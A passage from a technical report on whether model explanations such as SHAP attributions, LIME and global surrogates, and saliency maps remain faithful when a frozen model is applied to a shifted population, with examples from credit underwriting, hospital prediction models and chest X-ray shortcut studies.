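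Blattner and colleagues tested whether a list accounted for these changes by resampling the original applicants until its ten features had the same distributions as in the new data. They ran the model on the resampled population and divided the resulting change by the change observed in the new data. A ratio of 1 means that shifts in the ten features reproduce the whole change. They compared the original lists with lists made using the new data, which named either the features whose distributions had shifted most or those whose importance had changed most.

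| How the ten features were chosen | Change in average prediction: simple models | Change in average prediction: complex models | Fall in AUC: simple models | Fall in AUC: complex models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP importance in the original data | 0.91 | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Loss of accuracy when a feature is shuffled, original data | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Largest shift in distribution | 0.94 | 3.02 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
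| Largest change in importance | 2.17 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Random choice | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The SHAP lists from 2012 were still informative about the models' outputs, reproducing 91% of the change in the simple models' average prediction. For the complex models, they overestimated the change because features outside the list had pushed predictions the other way, and estimates from individual SHAP tools ranged from 0.39 to 1.95 times the actual change. The lists explained much less of the fall in AUC. This is unsurprising because a SHAP value describes how the model uses a feature, whereas accuracy also depends on how the feature relates to default.

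Features whose importance had changed most seem to explain the fall in AUC far better, but that result is doubtful. For the simple models, resampling on those features shifted the distribution of predictions 24 times as much as the real data did, as measured by the population stability index. A population this distorted could lower AUC by about the observed amount without reproducing what caused the real fall.

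Blattner and colleagues also used a test based on small stand-in models, each built from only ten features. The test distinguished poorly between good and bad lists, because even random features reproduced 65 to 72% of the fall in AUC.

The researchers did not repeat their faithfulness test on the 2010 and 2015 applicants, so it is unknown whether the lists that passed in 2012 would have passed again. They also combined a year soon after the financial crisis with a year well into the recovery, so opposite changes may have cancelled out.

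Their results do help interpret comparisons of feature rankings in large models. Two SHAP tools applied to the same complex model agreed on an average of only 2.7 of their ten features. When the researchers grouped features by the type of credit information, agreement rose to 8. Many of the 652 features were near-duplicates, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and small differences in method determined which of them appeared in each list. A change of year could have the same effect, so analysts should group related features before they conclude that a model's main drivers have changed. Changing the model can also alter the list, even when the population stays the same. A SHAP tool's lists for two different complex models trained on the same data shared an average of 3.4 features out of ten.

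### Reasons for refusing credit

When a US lender refuses an application, it sends the applicant a letter with reasons drawn from its model's attributions. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which draws on discussions with large banks, describes the rules as of April 2026. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the stated reasons must be the principal ones and accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored". Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. If the lender relied on a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the key factors that lowered that score. Neither law prescribes a method for finding the reasons, and guidance discourages giving more than four or five.

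In this report's terms, the law requires an explanation to be faithful to a particular decision, but not to be stable. A letter that accurately described a lender's decision in 2024 remains correct even if the lender would give the same applicant different reasons in 2026.

The lender must choose whom to compare the applicant with. Regulatory guidance gives two examples: applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark, and all applicants. Many banks use approved applicants as the reference population for SHAP. All three groups can change while the model stays the same. If a bank raises its passing mark, its approved applicants will have stronger records, and a refused applicant may receive different reasons for the same score, as in the loan example. Some lenders instead measure how far each factor falls below the highest score the model can give. FinRegLab notes that this benchmark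 needs no adjustment when the passing mark moves. It also does not depend on who applies, so only a new model would change it.

Banks then group related features into reasons and add up the Shapley values within each group. In FinRegLab's example, the four largest contributions to an applicant's risk all come from late card payments, with values of 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15. Without grouping, a letter with four reasons would list only late payments. Grouping combines them into one reason worth 0.70, which leaves room for high credit utilization (0.20), large unsecured balances (0.10) and a recent bankruptcy (0.10).

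FinRegLab also describes a way to check the reasons lenders give for refusing applicants. For each refused applicant and each stated reason, the lender replaces all the features behind that reason with the values of a randomly chosen strong applicant and runs the model again. The predicted risk should fall, and the reason should move down the list. The lender repeats this with other strong applicants, and with reasons left out of the letter, which should improve the score less. The method is limited because features in different groups can still be related, and because strong applicants may differ from the reference population used to compute the attributions. But it needs no outcomes, so a lender can run it on this year's applicants without waiting two years to see who defaults. The lender would then have evidence of faithfulness in the target population, which neither Tiwari nor Blattner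 and colleagues collected.

Some banks monitor how often each reason appears in their refusal letters after they deploy a model. A sudden increase in refusals for high credit utilization might come from a new marketing campaign, a change in credit policy or a change in the model. If the model is frozen, the increase does not mean that the reasons are wrong. A concept shift can also occur while these frequencies stay steady.

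Banks also track the population stability index of individual inputs. With hundreds of features, this produces many alarms about inputs that hardly affect the score, so some banks give more weight to the most predictive ones. But the weights come from the source population, and a feature that mattered little there may matter more for new applicants. Many banks let developers refit a model on newer data without the full validation required for a new one. If the lighter review checks only predictive performance, it could miss a change in the reasons that applicants receive.

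### The same clinical model at another hospital

Medical researchers often develop a model at one hospital and test it unchanged at others, and some now recompute SHAP values there too. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (Chunta, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for patients who have had a CT scan of the heart's arteries. It predicts who will have invasive angiography, in which doctors examine the arteries through a catheter, within 90 days. The researchers trained it on 8,823 patients in Calgary and applied it unchanged to 10,596 in Edmonton and 9,859 in Ottawa. The strongest predictors were age, the use of nitrates for chest pain and the lowest recorded HDL cholesterol. They applied SHAP to the Edmonton and Ottawa patients to see whether the model's reasoning "transferred to independent populations".

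SHAP values are not enough to fully answer that question, because their calculation does not use outcomes. Randomly shuffling which Edmonton patients were recorded as having gone on to angiography would lower the AUC to about 0.5 but leave the SHAP plot unchanged.

The outcome in this study is referral, which Chunta and colleagues stress is a decision about care and not a measure of disease. Such decisions vary between hospitals. Invasive angiography followed in 13.2% of cases in Calgary and 12.0% in Edmonton, but only 3.0% in Ottawa, where patients were similar in age and sex. Differences in illness may explain part of this gap, and local practice or record-keeping probably explains much of the rest. A SHAP plot for Ottawa would show how a model of Calgary's referrals scores Ottawa's patients, but not why Ottawa's doctors refer them.

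The study contains other evidence on whether a ranking carries over. Chunta and colleagues ranked the model's 156 variables by how much each had improved the fit in Calgary, then built a smaller model from the top 15 after removing near-duplicates. The smaller model had an AUC of 0.698 in Calgary and 0.687 in Edmonton, while the full model scored 0.701 in both cities. The omitted variables were therefore somewhat more useful in Edmonton than in Calgary, even though both cities are in Alberta and share provincial health records. The loss was small, but this comparison could detect it because it used outcomes.

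Shabaan, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning approach to predict treatment response in myofascial pain patients*, found a much larger loss of performance. They pooled six trials of injections for pain in the masseter, a chewing muscle, and predicted which patients would improve in pain, mouth opening and quality of life after three months. They trained two models at Fayoum University Hospital in Egypt and applied them unchanged to 639 patients from other hospitals and private practices. The AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.771 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and from 0.888 to 0.787 for XGBoost. Yet they report that SHAP rankings were consistent across models and cohorts, which they count as support for the models' robustness.

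The size of the fall is uncertain because the Fayoum figures come from only 55 test patients, and the paper gives the size of the Fayoum group as 493 in one place and 542 in another. But the direction is clear enough to show that a ranking can stay consistent while accuracy falls substantially.

One possible cause is the difference in treatments. Only 14 patients at Fayoum received platelet-rich fibrin, a preparation made from the patient's own blood, compared with 137 of the 639 patients elsewhere. The models had to learn its effect from at most 14 people. A SHAP value for one of the 137 could correctly describe how the model used the treatment, even though the model had very little evidence about it. A ranking averaged over all patients would not show this, so the researchers would have to examine the attributions for each treatment separately.

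A matching SHAP plot at a second hospital still shows that the features with the most influence on the model's scores vary about as much among the new patients as among the original ones. It is also evidence against some data errors. If the second hospital recorded cholesterol in different units, for example, the attributions for cholesterol would probably look very different. A mismatch can be harmless, for example if the second hospital's patients are all elderly, so age varies little.

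Researchers could test faithfulness at the new hospital as Blattner and colleagues did for credit models, by altering the top-ranked features of its patients and checking whether the predictions move more than when they alter random or closely correlated features. To test whether the features relate to the outcome as they did at the first hospital, researchers would need local outcomes. They could then fit a second model to the new hospital's data, explain both models on the same patients against the same reference population, and compare the results. Refitting the original model on resampled Calgary data would show how much difference to expect from chance alone. If a model fitted in Ottawa gave nitrates far less weight than the refitted Calgary models did, doctors in Ottawa would have reason to distrust the original explanation as an account of their own referrals, even if it described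 the Calgary model perfectly.

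## Surrogate models outside the population they were fitted on

A surrogate depends on its population more directly than a Shapley attribution does, because the analyst fits its rules or coefficients to the model on a particular set of inputs. On different inputs, the surrogate may match the model less well, even if neither has changed.

### How analysts fit surrogates

A global surrogate is a simple model g trained to imitate the whole of a model f. An analyst runs f on inputs from the source population P and trains g to predict f's outputs instead of real outcomes. Training selects the g that disagrees least with f on average over P. The reported fidelity, such as the share of inputs on which g and f reach the same decision, is also an average, usually over other inputs from P.

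The population affects the surrogate's coefficients as well as its fidelity. Suppose a risk score falls by 0.02 for each extra thousand of income up to 40 thousand and is flat above that. If income follows a normal distribution, the slope of the best-fitting line equals the model's average slope over the population (Stein's lemma). Here that is −0.02 times the share of applicants who earn less than 40 thousand. With a mean income of 60 thousand and a standard deviation of 20 thousand, the share is 16% and the surrogate's coefficient is −0.0032. If the mean rises to 80 thousand and the analyst refits the surrogate, the coefficient shrinks to −0.0005, even though the model has not changed.

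A local surrogate imitates the model only around one input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME. LIME generates many altered versions of the input, for example by deleting random words from a text, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. Its coefficients serve as the explanation.

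For tabular data, LIME draws numerical values from normal distributions that match each feature's statistics in the training data, and draws categories at their training frequencies (Burger, 2026, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*). An analyst who gives LIME newer data instead will therefore generate different rows, and may get different coefficients for the same person and the same frozen model.

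LIME's neighborhoods are also wider than the word "local" suggests. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) gives the default width of the weighting as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which is about 2.4 standard deviations for ten features measured in standard deviations. The paper found that LIME's broad sampling favors global effects over local ones, and that a narrower weighting only partly corrects this. An analyst can't keep narrowing it, because *s-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) found that the surrogate may degenerate as the width approaches zero.

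### Perfect fidelity with the wrong feature

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives a simple example of how a surrogate can fail. The model predicts a positive outcome when x₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate predicts one when x₁ ≥ 0. In population P the two features are perfectly correlated, so the surrogate and the model agree on every input and fidelity is 100%. In the target population Q the features are independent, and the surrogate no longer matches the model well.

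The size of the loss depends on the remaining correlation. If both features are normally distributed around zero with correlation ρ, the share of inputs on which the two rules agree is

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

Fidelity is 95.5% at a correlation of 0.99, 86% at 0.9, and 50% at 0, which is no better than tossing a coin.

In this example the real outcome depends only on x₁, so the surrogate correctly describes the outcome but not the model. Once the features become independent, the model's accuracy also falls to 50%, while the surrogate would still predict every outcome correctly. Anyone who had read the surrogate as an account of the model would have expected the model to work in Q. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that people use explanations to judge whether a model will transfer, for example from one hospital to another.

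Collecting more inputs from P would not reveal the mistake, because the two rules agree on all of them. An analyst could reveal it by changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed, but this creates inputs that never occur in P.

### How far fidelity can fall

Let D be the set of inputs on which the surrogate and the model disagree. If the surrogate and the model stay fixed, D is the same set in both populations. Only the share of inputs that fall in D changes, from P(D) in the population the surrogate was fitted on to Q(D) in the deployment population.

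The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one set of inputs:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets A

D is one of these sets, so the agreement rate cannot change by more than the total variation distance:

|Q(D) − P(D)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

Another bound uses the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which measures how many times more common an input is in Q than in P. If this ratio is never larger than M, then

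Q(D) = ∫ w(x) p(x) dx over D ≤ M × P(D)

A surrogate that disagrees with the model on 5% of P can therefore disagree on at most 20% of Q if M is 4.

In the earlier lender example, applicants with short credit records rise from 10% of P to 60% of Q, and the surrogate matched the model on every long record and half of the short ones. If applicants within each group stay the same, the total variation distance is 0.5, so fidelity could fall from 95% to as little as 45%. Short records are six times as common in Q, so M is 6 and disagreement can rise from 5% to at most 30%. It does reach 30% because every disagreement is among the short records. If the disagreements had all been among long records, fidelity would have improved.

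The density-ratio bound often isn't available. If incomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 thousand, and the mean rises from 60 to 80 thousand, the ratio is about 12 at an income of 120 thousand and keeps growing, so no finite M bounds it. The total variation distance is 0.38, so fidelity can still fall by at most 38 percentage points.

Neither bound limits the surrogate's error on inputs that are new in Q. The density ratio is infinite there, and the total variation bound allows the surrogate to be wrong on all of them. In the example of Lakkaraju and colleagues, all of P lies on the line where x₁ equals x₂, and practically none of Q does. The total variation distance is therefore 1, so the bound allows any fidelity. Retraining the model changes D, so neither bound applies afterward.

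### Measuring fidelity on the new population

An analyst who has inputs from Q and access to the model can measure the surrogate's fidelity on Q directly instead of relying on a bound. Fidelity depends only on the two models' outputs, so the analyst can run both on this month's applicants and count the disagreements without waiting for outcomes.

Sometimes this is impossible. An auditor may hold last year's outputs but no longer have access to the model, or a lender may know the make-up of a market that it has not yet entered. They can estimate fidelity on Q by reweighting inputs from P:

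estimated fidelity = Σ w(xᵢ) aᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)

Here aᵢ is 1 if the surrogate and the model agree on input i and 0 otherwise. Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants from P, of whom 900 have long records and 100 have short ones. Each long record gets a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and each short one a weight of 0.6/0.1, or 6. The weights add up to 400 for the long records and 600 for the short ones. The surrogate agrees with the model on all of the long records and half of the short ones, so estimated fidelity is (400 + 300)/1,000, or 70%, which is correct.

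The estimate is less precise than the sample size suggests, because 100 people carry most of the weight. A standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², gives an effective sample size of about 265. When there are many features, analysts usually estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish between inputs from P and Q, then converting its predicted odds into density ratios.

Reweighting cannot detect disagreements on inputs that are absent from P. In the two-feature example, it would estimate a fidelity of 100% whatever the weights, since the surrogate and the model agree on every available input. An analyst should therefore check how much of Q has no close counterpart in P before relying on the estimate.

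Weighting by groups, as in the lender's case, also assumes that people within each group stay the same. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) show in *ShapShift* how much this depends on the choice of groups. They use a surrogate tree to explain why a frozen model's average prediction differs between P and Q. Each leaf of the tree is a group of people. Part of the difference comes from changes in group sizes, and the rest comes from changes in the model's average prediction within groups.

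In one test, P consisted of people whose family history gave them a low risk of diabetes, and Q of people whose family history gave them a high risk. A neural network's average prediction was 0.083 higher in Q. Bewley and colleagues grew a ten-leaf tree in the usual way, to imitate the network's predictions, and it left 73% of the difference unexplained. A second ten-leaf tree, grown to make the average prediction within each leaf as similar as possible in P and Q, left 8.1% unexplained. Both trees used data from both populations. A surrogate that imitates a model well may therefore be a poor guide to why the model's outputs have shifted.

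Bewley and colleagues also tested the method on 250 shifts between US states and years in census data, and it left less than 6% of the change unexplained on average. But the analyst needs inputs from Q to grow the tree, and would probably have to grow a new one after the next shift.

### Surrogates in another state or county

In 2020, Lakkaraju and colleagues measured the loss of fidelity on real data. One dataset covered 31,000 defendants released on bail in two US states, and a neural network predicted whether they would commit new crimes. Another covered 22,000 patients in two California counties, and the model predicted whether they had diabetes. They built each surrogate using data from people in one state or county and tested it on people in the other.

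The table shows the share of people for whom each surrogate reached the same decision as the network. ROPE is the researchers' own method, and MUSE produces a set of if-then rules. LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time, so the researchers chose a few representative people and computed a local explanation for each. For everyone else, they used the explanation of the most similar representative.

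| Surrogate | Bail: original state | Bail: other state | Diabetes: original county | Diabetes: other county |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

MUSE lost the most fidelity. Lakkaraju and colleagues think this is because MUSE learns only from the original data, whereas LIME and SHAP also query the model on altered inputs. They found a similar pattern when they replaced the neural network with boosted trees, a random forest or a support vector machine.

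The figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. If the network classified 64% of defendants in the other state as low risk, a surrogate that predicted low risk for everyone would match it as often as LIME did. The SHAP figures also come from applying explanations to people other than those they were computed for, so they do not show that a SHAP attribution computed for a defendant in the other state would be wrong.

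### Preparing a surrogate for unknown shifts

ROPE is an attempt to build a surrogate that will survive a shift before anyone has data from Q. It looks for the surrogate with the smallest disagreement under the worst shift in a set Δ that the analyst specifies:

min over g of [ max over δ in Δ of the average loss between g(x + δ) and f(x + δ) ]

Each δ moves every person's features by the same amounts. The set Δ limits how far any one feature can move and how far all the features can move in total. Because the worst shift for the whole population is difficult to find, ROPE lets each person have a different worst δ, which gives an upper bound on the disagreement that any single shift in Δ can cause. For a linear surrogate, ROPE repeatedly finds the small change that makes the surrogate and the model disagree most, then adjusts the coefficients to reduce that disagreement. For rules, it tries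 a random sample of changes.

In the two-feature example, the algorithm can move x₂ without moving x₁. If it can move a feature by up to half a standard deviation, 38% of people have values close enough to zero for the move to make the two rules disagree. The surrogate based on x₁ therefore has a worst-case disagreement of 38%, and the one based on x₂ has none. ROPE would choose the surrogate based on x₂, even though the two are indistinguishable on P.

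On the bail and diabetes data, ROPE with several rule sets had the highest fidelity in both places. A small drop in fidelity does not mean that fidelity is high after the shift. For ROPE with one logistic regression, fidelity fell by only 0.02 on the bail data, to 0.59, which was below the 0.64 that LIME had after a much larger drop. This version of ROPE used one simple model where LIME used several, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preparing for shifts.

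Lakkaraju and colleagues also ran a test that came closer to measuring faithfulness. They explained a logistic regression, whose true coefficients were known, using surrogates built from the other state's data. The distance between the surrogate's coefficients and the true ones was 2.69 for ROPE with one logistic regression, 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME.

ROPE's protection depends on whether Δ resembles the shift that occurs. The researchers assumed small changes in a few features. A rise in short credit records from 10% to 60% is a different kind of shift, because it changes the proportion of each type of person and, even with ROPE, can concentrate people where the surrogate is wrong. A larger Δ would cover more shifts, but a simple surrogate would then have to match the model on a wider range of inputs, which would probably reduce its fidelity on P.

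*Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2020) avoids both the surrogate and the choice of Δ. It trains a second network alongside the model to estimate the model's errors, then ranks features by how much hiding each one raises the estimated error. Only a developer can use this method, because it has to be part of training, and the ranking concerns accuracy more than how the model reaches its outputs.

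### Why R² can fall when the surrogate has not become worse

For models that predict a number, analysts often measure fidelity by R². Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, calls the R² of the best linear surrogate the network's linearity score:

R² = 1 − (average squared gap between f and g) / (variance of f)

Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict house prices in California, using only areas in the middle 80% of the income distribution, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. Eshbaugh then used the areas with the lowest and highest incomes as shifted populations. The results are below, with root-mean-square errors against actual prices in units of $100,000.

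| Areas by income | R² between surrogate and network | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Bottom 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Top 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Eshbaugh concludes that the surrogate's fidelity drops sharply in the poorest areas because the network's behavior there is highly nonlinear. But R² also falls when the network's outputs vary less, even if the surrogate is as close to them as before. The poorest tenth of areas covers a narrow range of incomes, so the network's predicted prices there probably vary less too.

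The table allows a rough test of why R² fell. The surrogate's error is the sum of the network's error and the gap between the two models. If the network's errors are uncorrelated with that gap, the average squared gap is the surrogate's mean squared error minus the network's. This is 0.246 for the middle areas and 0.157 for the poorest ones, so the typical gap shrinks from about $50,000 to $40,000. Dividing each average squared gap by 1 − R² gives the variance of the network's outputs, whose standard deviation falls from about $84,000 to $47,000. By this calculation, the surrogate matched the network slightly more closely in dollars, and R² fell because the network's outputs varied less. If they had varied as much as in the middle areas, R² would have been about 0.78.

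The assumption behind this calculation fails in the richest areas and may be wrong elsewhere. In the richest areas, the surrogate's error is smaller than the network's, so the formula gives a negative squared gap. The correlation there must be −0.42 or more negative. In the poorest areas, a correlation of about −0.16 would mean that the gap had not shrunk, and a wider gap could account for the whole fall in R² only if the correlation were −0.44. A smaller spread of outputs is probably the main cause, but Eshbaugh's explanation could be partly right. Reporting the gap and the variance separately would settle the question.

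Eshbaugh also concludes that fidelity does not indicate accuracy, and the results from the richest areas support this. The surrogate's fidelity to the network, measured by R², was slightly higher there than in the middle areas, but the network's predictions had become worse than the surrogate's.

### Choosing where to measure fidelity, and against what

Burger separates the fitting distribution, from which the analyst draws inputs to build the surrogate, from the evaluation distribution, on which the surrogate has to match the model. The average squared gap on the evaluation distribution measures disagreement in absolute terms. Target-model skill compares it with that of a simple reference predictor r:

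skill = 1 − (average squared gap between f and g) / (average squared gap between f and r)

A skill of 1 means the surrogate matches the model perfectly, 0 means it does no better than the reference, and a negative value means it does worse. If the reference is the model's average output on the evaluation distribution, skill equals R².

After a shift, the analyst must decide whether to update the reference, as with Shapley values. Suppose the network's average prediction in California's poorest areas is $100,000 below its average in the middle areas. With the estimates above, the surrogate's skill in the poorest areas is 0.29 measured against the new average but 0.87 against the old one. The old average predicts prices in these areas poorly, so it is easy to improve on. The new average is the better reference for judging whether the surrogate explains differences among the new inputs.

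Burger trained a neural network on two features to test how fidelity varies within a neighborhood. For each of 50 inputs close to the network's decision boundary, Burger fitted a logistic regression to randomly generated inputs around it. The average squared gap in predicted probability was 0.0536 over the whole neighborhood but 0.1094 close to the chosen input, and skill was 0.742 overall but 0.258 close to the input. Only 4.3% of the generated inputs were that close, so they had little effect on the overall figures. Unlike in the California data, both the absolute and the relative measure were worse close to the input, so a lower spread of outputs cannot fully explain the difference. The difference may be smaller away from the decision boundary, because a simple model has more trouble imitating the network near it.

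Burger then compared fitting distributions using a random forest with six features from US census records. For each of 250 people, LIME fitted one surrogate to its usual generated rows and another to rows resampled from the 150 most similar people in the training data. Burger scored both on the 50 most similar people who had not been used in training. The average squared gap was 0.0172 for the usual method and 0.0064 for the surrogates fitted to real neighbors. The most important feature differed between the two surrogates in 90% of cases, compared with 8% when Burger only drew a new sample of real neighbors.

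One reason may be that the rows LIME generates often don't resemble real people. A test for unusual records flagged 36% of them, compared with 10% of real people in a separate sample. But the two methods also differ in how widely they sample, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. The surrogates that fit better are also not necessarily more faithful in the features they use. When Burger shuffled the columns of the real neighbors independently, which breaks correlations, the most important feature changed in about 20% of cases, but the average gap stayed almost the same.

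Researchers still often score LIME only on generated rows. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), for instance, defines local fidelity as agreement between the surrogate and the model on data generated around the input. This score could stay high after a shift because it includes no one from Q. To test a surrogate for a new applicant, a lender could find the 50 most similar recent applicants, run the surrogate and the model on them, and report the average gap and the skill.

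## Saliency maps and text highlights on inputs from a new source

Developers and doctors often check a few saliency maps to see whether a model relies on sensible evidence. If the maps look sensible, they may take that as a sign that the model will also work at another hospital.

### How saliency and occlusion maps work

A gradient saliency map scores each pixel by how strongly the output responds to a very small change in that pixel's brightness:

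mᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

If the model's confidence is already near its maximum, a small change to any one pixel may barely affect it, so the map can give low scores even to the pixels that made the confidence high.

An occlusion map shows how much a model's output changes when each part of the image is covered. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, divided X-rays into a 15 × 15 grid, set one square at a time to zero, and recorded the change in output. This method misses evidence that appears twice. If either of two shadows is enough for a diagnosis, covering one changes the output little, so both get low scores.

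Integrated gradients compares the image x with a baseline image x′, often a black one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the straight path from x′ to x and multiplies the average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Expected gradients averages this result over many baselines drawn from a reference population, much as SHAP does. Grad-CAM uses the last layers of the network, which represent the image on a coarse grid. It weights each channel of that grid by its average gradient, sums the channels, keeps the positive part and stretches the result over the image.

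For a frozen model, the plain gradient map of an image stays the same even if the hospital's other images change. An occlusion map also depends on the value that fills the covered square, and integrated gradients also depend on the baseline. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed how much these choices can matter in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They took a network that reads handwritten digits from pixels between 0 and 1, and subtracted 1 from every pixel. They then adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel the change, so that the new network gave each shifted image the same output as the original network gave the unshifted one.

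The plain gradients stayed the same, but maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel value changed. These maps assign no importance to pixels with a value of 0, which were the black background in the original coding and the white strokes of the digit after the shift. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also changed, because zero now meant white. A baseline set to the darkest value in the data moved with the shift and gave the same map as before, but it no longer did so when the researchers added a checkered pattern instead of a constant.

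Two hospitals that store brightness on different scales could therefore get different maps even if their models treat any given patient the same way. Before comparing maps, an analyst should check that the baseline represents the same picture at both sites.

### The chest X-ray models

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using X-rays from one or two of these institutions, then measured the AUC on X-rays from all three.

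| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

On a pooled test set from NIH and Mount Sinai, the network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931, far higher than at either one separately. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a model could do well on the pooled set by recognizing the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

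Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing training images so that only the pneumonia rates differed. When the rate was 5% at both Mount Sinai and NIH, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had just 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

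Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right were especially informative, but the network didn't depend on them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions, on average. Some of those regions must lie over the lungs, so a pneumonia model could use hospital-specific features there and still produce a saliency map that looks medically sensible.

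Newer models for tissue samples also encode information about an image's source. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) reports that the hospital could be identified from the internal representations of three such networks with an AUC of 0.978 to 0.999. But a model that can recognize the hospital doesn't necessarily use it to make a diagnosis. For one network, an adjustment that hid the hospital lowered the AUC for tumors from 0.977 to 0.929 at hospitals left out of training.

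DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case. Several published COVID-19 detectors had been trained on positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and negative X-rays from NIH, so they could use any difference between the sources to predict the disease. The researchers trained a network on similar data and tested it on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Its AUC fell from 0.992 on new images from the original sources to 0.76 on the Spanish images. For a network trained on the Spanish images, the AUC fell from 0.995 on new Spanish images to 0.70 on images from the original sources.

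They then made maps with expected gradients, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the left and right markers, the image edges and the shoulders. To check whether these regions affected the output, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted probability of COVID-19 in the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. In the positive image it fell only slightly, to 99%, although the change in log odds was still larger than for almost all of 1,000 random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders of a negative image into the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the prediction.

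### Whether the original maps would have exposed the shortcut

The maps probably would have revealed the problem with the markers even without images from Spain, since DeGrave and colleagues saw the markers highlighted in images from the training sources. The swaps didn't need images from Spain either. But a viewer would have had to look at more than a few maps and know that positive and negative images carried different markers. A highlighted shoulder or diaphragm is harder to interpret. The researchers found it suspicious because they knew that patients' positions differed between the sources.

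When the researchers cropped the markers out of the images and retrained the network, it performed no better on new hospitals, probably because it could use other differences instead. Some of these, such as contrast and sharpness, are spread over the whole image and vary with the X-ray machine and its software. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) trained networks on healthy patients to recognize only these two properties, then applied them to COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 images. The networks distinguished the collection's positive images from its negative ones with an AUC of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast, although they had not been trained to detect the disease.

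A COVID-19 detector trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images and 0.57 to 0.61 on three other collections. If such a model relied on the contrast of the lungs, its saliency map would highlight the lungs. Because the map shows only where the evidence is, it would not distinguish this shortcut from signs of the disease, which are also in the lungs.

Testing at another hospital can also fail to reveal a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues note that patients' sex and position were related to COVID-19 status in both of their datasets, so some of the remaining AUC of 0.76 may have come from those two factors.

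### Plausible maps and performance at a new site

If saliency maps reliably indicate whether a model will transfer, models whose maps match the regions doctors mark should do better after a shift. Viviano and colleagues tested this by creating shifts between training and test data. In one experiment, 90% of the pneumonia cases in the training data came from X-rays taken from one direction, while most of those in the test data came from the other. An ordinary network scored an AUC of 0.20, far below chance, compared with 0.76 when direction and disease were unrelated.

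They then tried several training methods meant to make the network rely on the areas inside boxes that experts had drawn around the pneumonia. They scored the maps by overlap, measured as the Jaccard similarity between the boxed pixels and the most highlighted pixels. One method raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap for gradient maps fell from 0.10 to 0.08. Another raised the overlap to 0.17, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues found no strong relation between overlap and performance across the real X-ray experiments, but they did find one in artificial images where the shortcut was a small box in a corner.

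This doesn't contradict the marker swaps. A map can point to a shortcut in a separate part of the image, as in the artificial data, and still give little warning when the shortcut lies inside the lungs. The average maps of Viviano and colleagues also showed that the network used the shoulders more when disease and direction were linked in its training data. But they could compare that network with one trained without the link, which a hospital with a single model cannot do. Their samples were small and their shifts unusually severe, so a weaker relation may exist elsewhere.

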